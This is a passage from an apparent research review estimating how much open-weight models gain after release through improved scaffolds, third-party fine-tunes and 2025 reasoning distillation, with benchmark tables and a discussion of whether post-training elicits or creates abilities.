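For the 2026 olympiad, the team prepared another version of the larger model and compressed its weights to make it run faster. On the 2025 problems, compression cut the model's single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast, and the team accepted the lower score so that it could generate more answers. The system ran live under the contestants' time and submission limits, on up to 760 NVIDIA processors, and scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

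### What a better scaffold adds

Programming contests suit repeated sampling because a grader can score each program. Agents doing longer jobs, such as repairing software or operating other applications, depend more on their scaffold. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains from changing only the scaffold. Three open models started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. Each model then analyzed its own failures and proposed small changes to its scaffold. For example, one change instructed MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early, and another interrupted it after 50 tool messages if it seemed stuck.

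The scores below, in per cent, are before and after these changes. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs and AppWorld of tasks in simulated applications.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 to 53.9 | 46.0 to 52.5 | 48.6 to 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 to 36.7 | 19.5 to 41.5 | 22.5 to 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 to 57.0 | 52.0 to 55.5 | 44.4 to 85.0 |

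In log-odds, the gains range from 0.14 for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified to 1.96 for the same model on AppWorld, with a median of about 0.5. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues kept a change only if it did no harm on either of two groups of tasks, then reported scores on those same groups.

The weak starting scaffold is a more serious problem. Vats and Golev (2026) report in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that MiniMax had given M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their improved scaffold still left the model almost 28 points below MiniMax's score. On that test, they recovered part of the performance MiniMax had already demonstrated, so there was no post-release gain.

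Differences between established scaffolds are usually smaller. Vats and Golev ran MiniMax M2.5 on 50 terminal tasks with three popular ones. It solved 38% with Goose and 46% with either OpenHands or OpenCode, a difference of four tasks that could be due to chance. Token use varied far more. Goose used about 37,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 843,000 and OpenCode 1.5 million, although the scaffolds count tokens slightly differently.

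*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing three open models with three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was about 1 percentage point for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which scored 84.1% with the Pi scaffold and 91.6% with OpenCode. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already above 95%, which left little room for a difference. Here too, a scaffold that used fewer tokens could do nearly as well. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of tasks with Pi, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% with mini-swe-agent, using 2.6 million.

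This extra inference costs little when the model is cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives costs per SWE-bench Verified task from $0.08 for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for the closed Claude Opus 4.1. A scaffold that used 40 times as many tokens would raise the DeepSeek cost to about $3 per task.

### Searching for a scaffold, or just trying again

Developers can also have a program search for a better scaffold by writing and testing many versions. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) reports that a full search raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 42.7%, from 34.8% with the better of two hand-written scaffolds. The search took 38 hours and 741 million input tokens. Some of the gain is probably luck, because it amounts to seven of the 89 tasks, each attempted once, and the winning scaffold was chosen and scored on the same tasks. The paper's results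 for gpt-oss-120b are more convincing because they come from separate test questions. On three text-classification datasets, a full search raised that model's average accuracy from 41.6% to 48.6%, or about 0.3 in log-odds.

Searching for a better scaffold uses a lot of computation that could instead go to extra attempts with the old one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at similar budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, searching did no better than simple methods of using extra attempts, and the scaffolds it found carried over poorly to new tasks. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, however, scaffolds developed for each task beat the comparison method by 80%. The value of searching seems to depend heavily on the task.

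Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether better scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or only make it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the scaffolds of open models, then ran each version up to 128 times per task. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the new scaffold raised gpt-oss-20b's single-attempt accuracy by 25 points. But when given 64 attempts per case, the model solved 53 of 100 cases at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one, so almost all the gain came from solving the same cases more reliably. The new scaffold therefore mainly helps users who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, since someone who can check 64 answers would do nearly as well with the old one.

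Scaffolds that control tools can do more, because they determine what information the model receives. On one question about a film's producer, the old scaffold for Qwen3-8B searched twice for nearly the same thing and never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Such cases were uncommon among the hardest questions of that benchmark, where the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to at most 73.2%.

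On the hardest AppWorld tasks, new scaffolds raised the corresponding share for gpt-oss-120b from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues had run the model at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, which was available at release, it reached 92.1% with the old scaffold.

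## How much have later fine-tunes of open model families added?

Fine-tuning, unlike a better scaffold, changes the released weights. Later fine-tunes have scored anywhere from below the best version the developer had already published to more than 20 percentage points above it. These figures exclude models trained to copy another model's long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama.

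### Early Llama and Mistral models, and OLMoE

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, and the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B that September (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Both attracted many fine-tunes, but the evidence of their gains is weak. Meta published LLaMA without an instruction-tuned version, so there was no official baseline for fine-tunes such as Orca. Training on a few thousand examples could also raise a model's scores on popular chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT Bench. Such gains did not always carry over to harder skills, according to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models.

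OLMoE, a small model from the American research institute Ai2, provides a clearer measurement. Ai2 released it in September 2024 and a second instruction-tuned version in early 2025. Most of the pretraining stayed the same, but the model's average score on Ai2's post-training tests rose from 35 to 48, a gain of 0.54 in log-odds.

It is less clear whether all 13 points came from improving the weights people had already downloaded. Interconnects' definition of "post-training" includes training on high-quality text near the end of pretraining. If Ai2 redid that stage, the second version started from an earlier point in training than the finished base model. Outsiders could still have tried this, because Ai2 publishes its training data and code along with the weights.

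Interconnects argues that such jumps happen because post-training mostly brings out abilities a model acquired in pretraining. People who think post-training teaches new skills can point to very large fine-tuning sets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, which improved results with up to 14.3 million examples. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a developer with a good post-training team can find most existing abilities before release, but the gain from new skills that outsiders teach the model depends on data and methods the developer may not have.

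### Qwen3 fourteen months later

Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025. In June 2026, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues reported in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* on OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to work as agents. The team tested them on seven benchmarks, including software repair, command-line jobs, medical tasks and finance. The average score rose from 10.2% to 27.9% for Qwen3-8B (a gain of 1.23 in log-odds) and from 22.8% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B (a gain of 1.01).

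The team collected tasks such as fixing faulty software and answering questions that people had posted about their computers. It had another open model, Z.AI's GLM-4.7, do the tasks, and trained Qwen3 on recordings of the work. The larger Qwen3 model learned from 100,000 recordings. The smaller one learned from 10,000 and then went through reinforcement learning on about 5,000 short programming problems. GLM-4.7 did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen3, so nobody could have used this exact training method then.

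Training the smaller model took little compute. Each run on 10,000 recordings took 160 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), and the reinforcement learning took about 1,100. The team ran over 100 experiments to find the right data and training procedure, which at 160 GPU-hours each comes to at least 16,000. Raoof and colleagues published both, so the next person only needs compute for the final run.

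The experiments also show that a fine-tune can easily fail. The team trained Qwen3-8B on tasks from 95 different sources and compared the results on three agent tests. The best source produced an average score of 18.8%, and the worst produced 2.0%, below the 2.7% that Qwen3-8B scored with the same scaffold before fine-tuning. The strongest teacher model did not produce the best student. Of five teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks itself, but its student had the lowest average, 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student.

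The order of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning raised the original Qwen3-8B's average only from 2.7% to 3.6%, but it added 6.6 points to a copy that had first been trained on recordings. A developer who tried only reinforcement learning before release could easily have concluded that the model had little room to improve as an agent.

Some of the 18-point gain probably comes from Qwen3-8B's very low starting scores of 1.3% on the finance test and 3.8% on the medical one. Raoof and colleagues note that the model worked poorly with their main scaffold. A model that fails because it can't follow a scaffold's format can gain a lot of points by learning the format. They reduced this problem by using each model's best score across several scaffolds, including for the original Qwen3-8B.

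### Legal work with Kimi, GLM and the American models

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has published gains on much newer and larger models. It measures these gains on its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in which an agent reads a client's files and drafts legal documents. *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* explains that Harvey built LAB to compare agents and to support research on improving them. Harvey therefore designed the test and also trained the model for it.

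Harvey worked with the training company Fireworks to apply reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The training used about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's. On LAB tasks kept out of training, the model's completion rate almost doubled, rising by 9 percentage points. This implies an increase from roughly 10% to 19%, or about 0.7 in log-odds. On a related set of 50 contract tasks, the rate rose by 2 points, the equivalent of one task.

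The training used about 150 of NVIDIA's B300 processors for two months, or roughly 220,000 GPU-hours. That is about 200 times the GPU-hours used for Qwen3-8B's reinforcement learning, and on much newer hardware. An earlier trial on Kimi K2.6 had a smaller effect. Fireworks reports that reinforcement learning raised that model's mean score on LAB from 0.863 to 0.886.

Harvey also found improvements on tests it had not trained for, but one comparison also changed the scaffold. On APEX Agents, a test of professional work from the company Mercor, Harvey ran its fine-tune in its own scaffold and compared the result with Mercor's published score for Kimi K3. Harvey's scaffold alone raised the original Kimi K3's score on the corporate-law tasks by 8.7 points, from 58.8% to 67.5%, so that part of the difference did not come from fine-tuning. On the hard part of a test of professional reasoning, which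 has questions to answer but no agent work, fine-tuning raised the score only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not a significant change.

A result on GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, is easier to interpret because the scaffold stayed the same before and after the fine-tuning. The task was to search a company's documents for risks before a merger. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the grading criteria with a scaffold that let it delegate reading to copies of itself. After Harvey and its partner Baseten trained it on its own most thorough runs, it met 60.1%, a gain of 0.57 in log-odds. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model to delegate more, which did not require a stronger model as a teacher. A developer could have found this gain before release if it had tested the model on merger documents.

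LAB's scoring rule affects how large a gain looks. A task has about 50 criteria on average and counts as completed only if the agent meets all of them. On *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI, Kimi K3 met 93.5% of the criteria but completed only 12.9% of the tasks, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% and completed 27.1%. A fine-tune that stops a model from leaving out small details can therefore double its completion rate while raising the share of criteria it meets by less than three percentage points.

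In November 2026, Harvey extended its legal training to four American open-weight models: Meta's Muse Spark Open, Reflection's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The first two had come out only in mid-October, and *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called their release a step change for American open models. One of the four passed 30% on LAB after training. But a preference grader, which picks the better of two pieces of work, showed no significant improvement. The scoring rule may explain the disagreement, since a document that meets 96% of the criteria can look much like one that meets 94%.

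How impressive 30% is depends on the model's score before legal training. Without any such training, Muse Spark Open completed 25.0% of the tasks in Vals AI's tests, Beam 4.6%, and Inkling and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 3.75% each. To pass 30%, Muse Spark Open would need about 5 more points, and each of the others would need more than 25. These differences are approximate because Vals AI runs LAB with its own changes to the scaffold.

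The table shows the gains for individual models on one scale. It includes Thomson Reuters' further training of Qwen3.5-397B. The company also reports improvements in abilities it had not targeted and almost no loss of others.

| Released model | Published | Measure | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | Seven agent benchmarks | 10.2% | 27.9% | 1.23 |
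| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Seven agent benchmarks | 22.8% | 44.8% | 1.01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | LAB tasks completed | about 10% | about 19% | about 0.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Criteria met in merger review | 46.1% | 60.1% | 0.57 |
| OLMoE Instruct | September 2024 | Ai2's post-training tests | 35% | 48% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Four groups of benchmarks | 65.1% | 71.9% | 0.32 |

The two largest gains are for Qwen3 models, the only ones in the table that could barely do the kind of work tested before fine-tuning. The smallest gain is for a large recent model on a broad set of benchmarks. This fits METR's finding that further work added little to GPT-4, which its developer had already tuned well. But the people who made each fine-tune also reported its gain, and a team whose fine-tune failed would probably not have announced it.

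### What 31 separate fine-tunes had in common

*One Offset, Many Models* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) uses a more even sample. It examines "decision models", small models that people fine-tune to choose one of a few labels for a record. In one test item, an old email specifies delivery by post but a signed order specifies courier, and the model must pick the confirmed method from four options. Dang and Ngo took models with the relevant tag from Hugging Face in order of downloads, usually one per group, regardless of quality. The sample contained 31 fine-tunes by 26 groups, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B.

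On 36 benchmarks, nine of the fine-tunes gained less than 8 points over the model they started from, thirteen gained 8 to 15, and nine gained 15 to 25. Dang and Ngo examined the weights to find out whether the models in these groups had learned different things.

A language model consists largely of matrices. Each matrix W receives a list of numbers x, which depends on the prompt, and outputs Wx. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output becomes Wx + ΔWx. The added term ΔWx depends on the prompt, because x does. Dang and Ngo removed that dependence in three steps:

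1. They ran 300 training prompts through the fine-tuned model and recorded the average input x̄ at every changed matrix, with a separate average for the position where the model gives its answer.
2. They multiplied this average by the change in the weights. The result, ΔWx̄, is a fixed list of numbers called the offset.
3. They went back to the original model and added the offset to each matrix's output, in place of ΔWx.

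The resulting model adds the same numbers whatever the prompt contains, so this offset can't store the answer to a test question or detect a type of contract. If the model answers two questions differently, the difference must come from the original weights.

Even so, offsets reproduced much of the usual gain. The offset alone gave 7.5 points on average for the thirteen fine-tunes that gained 8 to 15, and only slightly more, 8.5 points, for seven of the nine that gained 15 to 25. Dang and Ngo also averaged the offsets of several groups' fine-tunes into one set of constants, a "shared offset", and added it to the original models. Without any training, Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.5 points and the other two models gained 8.8 each. For Qwen3.5-2B, the shared offset recovered about three quarters of the median fine-tune's 11.7-point gain.

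Dang and Ngo tested whether the offset only corrected a bias toward certain answer labels, such as choosing option A too often. They adjusted the labels' scores directly, using the correct answers to find the best adjustment, and gained at most 1.2 points. Offsets from twelve fine-tunes made for other purposes, such as coding or medicine, changed the results by between −2.4 and +2.0 points. The useful offset therefore comes from training on decisions, and it changes how the model processes a question before it reaches an answer.

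When Dang and Ngo removed the offset from the fine-tunes that had gained at least 8 points, leaving only the part that depends on the prompt, these models kept a median of 94% of their gain. The offset therefore can't be said to cause most of the gain, since the two parts mostly fix the same mistakes. The offset does show that a typical gain was within reach of the original weights. This supports the view that ordinary fine-tuning brings out existing ability, at least for small models choosing among labels.

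Six of the strongest fine-tunes gained 20.0 to 24.3 points, but the offset reproduced only 29% to 47% of each gain. The remaining 11.6 to 16.1 points depended on the prompt. Two others gained 21.7 and 24.9 points, but their offsets alone made the original model worse.

Offsets from different groups raised scores on largely the same benchmarks, but the benchmarks that showed additional gains differed much more from model to model. Dang and Ngo also tried to transfer the additional gain of one strong fine-tune, H2O-Lightning-4B, by training Qwen3.5-4B on its answers. The new model's improvements were unrelated to the benchmarks where H2O-Lightning-4B had its advantage. Some of the additional gain may come from test material the models had seen in training, since it averaged 6.9 points on seven benchmarks that share many passages with a public training collection and 5.0 points on the other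 benchmarks, although those others accounted for most of the gain.

### The typical fine-tune and the best one

A fine-tune downloaded at random should give roughly the typical gain, but a developer estimating the worst case needs the largest gain, because users can pick the best fine-tune. In both groups of fine-tunes with comparable results, the largest gain was more than twice the median. Among the ten decision models based on Qwen3.5-2B, the median gain was 11.7 points and the largest was 24.9. Raoof and colleagues compared their fine-tune of Qwen3-32B with five others, and the six gained 22.0, 18.1, 11.9, 5.3, 4.1 and 3.9 points, a median of 8.6.

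The ordinary fine-tune is probably worse than these medians suggest. Dang and Ngo excluded six decision models that gained nothing or fell below their starting model, although some may just have been unsuited to the shared prompt. OpenThoughts-Agent's competitors were also not a random selection, since they were among the better-known attempts.

A user can also choose a different fine-tune for each job. The OpenThoughts-Agent model had the highest average, but NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B beat it on the medical benchmark, 62.6% to 47.8%. Taking the best of the six fine-tunes on each of the seven benchmarks gives an average of 47.0%, about 2 points above the best single model and 24 above the original Qwen3-32B.

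A developer can find the typical gain fairly easily before release. In Dang and Ngo's own experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on only 8,000 public examples raised its score by 9.9 points. The gain stayed between 9.0 and 11.3 points when they used four times as many examples, many more kinds of task or a strong model's answers. The strongest fine-tunes in the audit gained about twice as much, but a developer who ran these five experiments would see the scores level off and might reasonably take that level as the limit.

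The best result also depends on how many people try. Suppose that the gains from n fine-tunes come from the same distribution and arrive in random order. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next fine-tune has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record, or about 3% after 31 fine-tunes. If another 31 appear, the chance that at least one beats the old record is 50%, while the median will probably have barely moved. An estimate of the worst case therefore has to include a guess at how many serious attempts people will make. Real records should be broken more often than in this calculation, because some teams, such as OpenThoughts-Agent, publish their recipes, which lets later attempts start from the best earlier one.

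## What did the reasoning distillation of 2025 add?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models, which it made by training published weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families to imitate R1's long written reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, released four months earlier, scores between 16.5% and 26.7%, depending on who runs the test. The gain is 2.0 to 2.6 in log-odds, well above the 1.2 that OpenThoughts-Agent later added to Qwen3-8B.

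### How DeepSeek made the six models

The company describes its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had four steps:

1. DeepSeek trained its own large base model, V3-Base, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check.
2. It had a version of the model from partway through this training answer a large collection of questions several times each. It kept only correct answers and threw out ones that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming.
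3. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation.
4. It fine-tuned each smaller model on the whole set, going through it two or three times. The smaller models got no reinforcement learning.

The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Even three passes over it amount to less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Creating the examples took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. The rest of the work on R1 and an earlier version, R1-Zero, cost about $284,000, not counting V3's pretraining.

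DeepSeek compared the six models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than with the models it had started from, so the starting scores have to come from other sources. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Sky-T1* (NovaSky, a group at Berkeley) report scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which each team tested while building its own reasoning model. For the 7B size, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek's model, including on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

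| Model and test | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 16.5–26.7% | 72.6% | 46–56 | 1.98–2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 76.2–84.0% | 94.3% | 10–18 | 1.15–1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA Diamond | 45.5–49.0% | 62.1% | 13–17 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 51.3% | 36 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 70.8% | 88.0% | 17 | 1.11 |
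| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 24.6% | 33.2% | 9 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 34.5% | 18 | 0.99 |

The 7B rows are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so the general instruction-tuned model is probably too weak a baseline for the two mathematics tests. On GPQA, the starting score of 24.6% is no better than guessing. The GPQA figures also depend heavily on who ran the test, since DeepSeek's own test of the distilled model gave 49.1% rather than 33.2%.

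The largest of the six models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had released a month earlier. It scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, 94.5% on MATH-500, 65.2% on GPQA Diamond and 57.5% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as the 32B Qwen model. Majority voting over 64 answers raised its AIME score to 86.7%. DeepSeek's paper gives no scores for Llama 3.3 before the training, so it doesn't show how much the model gained.

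All these gains are measured over default scores, not over any prediction by Alibaba or Meta.

### About 1,000 examples gave most of the gain

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how little data such training needs. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped questions that had formatting faults or that Qwen2.5 could already solve. They chose 1,000 of the rest, across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 7 GPU-hours.

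Ye and colleagues used just 817 problems, with solutions from people, R1 and other models. NovaSky used 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Its post was online by 9 January, before R1 came out, so NovaSky discovered the method independently of DeepSeek.

| Fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
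| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 1.91 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% | 56.7% | 1.28 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 16.7% | 43.3% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | 804,745 | 16.5–26.7% | 72.6% | 1.98–2.60 |

s1 achieved 65% of DeepSeek's log-odds gain and LIMO achieved 73%, both with roughly a thousandth of the data. Each gain is measured from that team's own starting score. NovaSky's training run took 152 GPU-hours and cost about $450. At the same hourly price, the s1 run would have cost about $20.

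These costs leave out the work of finding the right examples. Ye and colleagues picked their 817 problems from tens of millions, partly by checking which ones R1 and its 32B student often failed. Selection made a large difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from their pool of 59,000, it scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the chosen set under the same settings. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, which is not a clear improvement on a 30-problem test. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

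### Smaller models needed far more data

NovaSky also tried 7B and 14B models and saw only modest improvements. A 14B coding model, for example, rose from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench, and the smaller models often produced repetitive text. Later that month, DeepSeek's 14B model scored 69.7% on AIME 2024. An estimate of the room for improvement based on NovaSky's small-model experiments would have proved far too low within weeks.

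The OpenThoughts project gives the clearest picture of how the gain depends on the training data. It produced four successive fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, older problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| About 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
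| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

OpenThoughts' first attempt didn't improve AIME scores and made the model worse at programming. Its last attempt beat DeepSeek's 7B distillation by an average of 12.4 points over twelve tests. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the project also changed the questions and the teacher after more than 1,000 experiments. Guha and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on AM-Distill, a larger set of 1.4 million examples. That model scored 28.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 42.1% over the twelve tests, compared with 55.3% for OpenThoughts' best model.

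The new skill was also narrow. On the agent benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues later used for OpenThoughts-Agent, DeepSeek's 7B model averaged 0.5% and OpenThoughts' best 7B model averaged 0.6%.

### What reasoning training was worth in compute

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of early reasoning training, starting with OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond. It fitted an S-shaped curve to GPT models without reasoning training and estimated that matching o1 on this curve would take about 9 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, with several OpenAI models, and then with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute spent on these models.

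Epoch AI calls parts of the method "quite suspicious". OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which model each reasoning model started from, and the newer models may include other improvements. All the models are closed, but Epoch AI's estimate that GPQA Diamond scores rise about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute allows a rough check on open weights. At that rate, Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 13 to 17 points from distillation would match the effect of multiplying its pretraining compute by 12 to 24. The rate comes from other models, so this shows only that the distillation gain was similar in size to the gain in the closed models.

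Part of the benefit comes from training and part from the longer answers that trained models write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be used to separate the two because users can switch its extended thinking off. Epoch AI found that moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking gave roughly half of the total gain, and switching extended thinking on gave the other half. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.

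Longer answers probably account for more than half of the improvement. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the first step already included some extra inference. With extended thinking, it wrote 10 to 20 times as many again.

However, longer answers alone don't reproduce the gain. When Muennighoff and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the result still fell short of s1. The fine-tuned model could benefit from extra tokens. When it was about to stop reasoning, software could add the word "Wait", which made the model continue and often catch its own mistake. Controlling the length of reasoning this way raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% without changing the weights.

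About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, though most improved by more than 5 points. Gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken, and large in mathematics, where software can check answers and developers had worked hard.

### Did the training create the ability or bring it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 had seen so much reasoning in pretraining that their 1,000 examples just "activated" an existing ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim, calling reasoning ability "latent in pretrained weights". Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the number of examples a model needs depends on how much relevant knowledge it gained in pretraining, not on how hard the task is.

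To test this, they trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and design with less mathematics in its pretraining, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5. The hypothesis predicts this gap, but both scores were measured after training, so some of the gap may have existed before training.

The accuracy of the examples is better evidence. Only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set were correct, and Guha and colleagues found that none of their methods for filtering out wrong answers helped significantly. If the models were learning mathematics from the examples, wrong answers should have hurt their performance more. They were more likely learning to reason at length and check their work, using mathematics they already knew.

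Reinforcement learning provides evidence that doesn't depend on a teacher, since the model trains only on its own attempts. DeepSeek's large base model solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems at the start of this training and 77.9% later on. DeepSeek's explanation, in a supplement to the published version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, is close to the elicitation view. It says that the base model could already produce plausible solutions because it had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

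According to the supplement, some of the web pages used for pretraining contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out a base model's earlier exposure to reasoning traces as the explanation, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

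Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the disagreement precise by asking what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Asking whether it could ever write a correct solution is not useful, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. They call training elicitation if it makes answers the model could already produce within that number of attempts more frequent, and creation if it brings new answers within reach.

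Their mathematics shows why elicitation can look like creation. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. The best possible trained model then gives each answer y to a question x a probability proportional to

p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training adds 1/β to the log-odds of success on every question. With β at 0.1, that is a gain of 10. A question the model used to get right once in a thousand attempts would then have a success rate of about 96%. One it got right once in a billion attempts would still be at about 0.002%.

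This suggests giving the original model many attempts per problem, as Kim and colleagues did with scaffolds. If it solves nearly every problem the trained model does at least once, training mainly made the model more reliable. However, GPQA questions have four options, so ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, and success over many attempts means little. AIME is a better test because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a correct number can still follow from faulty reasoning. The result also depends on the number of attempts, since a problem the model can't solve in 64 attempts may be solvable in 10,000. The 64-attempt vote on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct doesn't answer the question either, because a vote fails when the right answer is present but uncommon.

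There are also good arguments that distillation did more than elicit existing abilities. Over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the Qwen2.5-32B base model to only 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% from imitating R1. Li and Liu note that examples from a stronger model can teach behaviour the student would rarely or never have produced alone. Someone who favours elicitation can answer that reinforcement learning is just a slow way to search, and that a longer or better run would have closed the gap. But 17,000 examples did not raise Qwen2.5-7B's AIME score, while over a million raised it by 54 points, which looks more like teaching new abilities than eliciting existing ones.

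The mathematics also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities. The formula assumes that training stays tied to the original model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Each stage could amplify answers that had been too rare to find before the previous stage, so the final model may have gone well beyond what the original could practically reach.

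### What each view implies for predicting gains

If most of the gain is elicitation, a developer could estimate much of it before release by sampling many answers or running a small fine-tune. Such a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B later cost around $20, but Alibaba could hardly have run it in September 2024. The training examples came from models that show their long reasoning, and Guha and colleagues credit the later release of such models, including QwQ and R1, with making this kind of distillation possible. An ability can therefore be in the weights before anyone has the means to elicit it.

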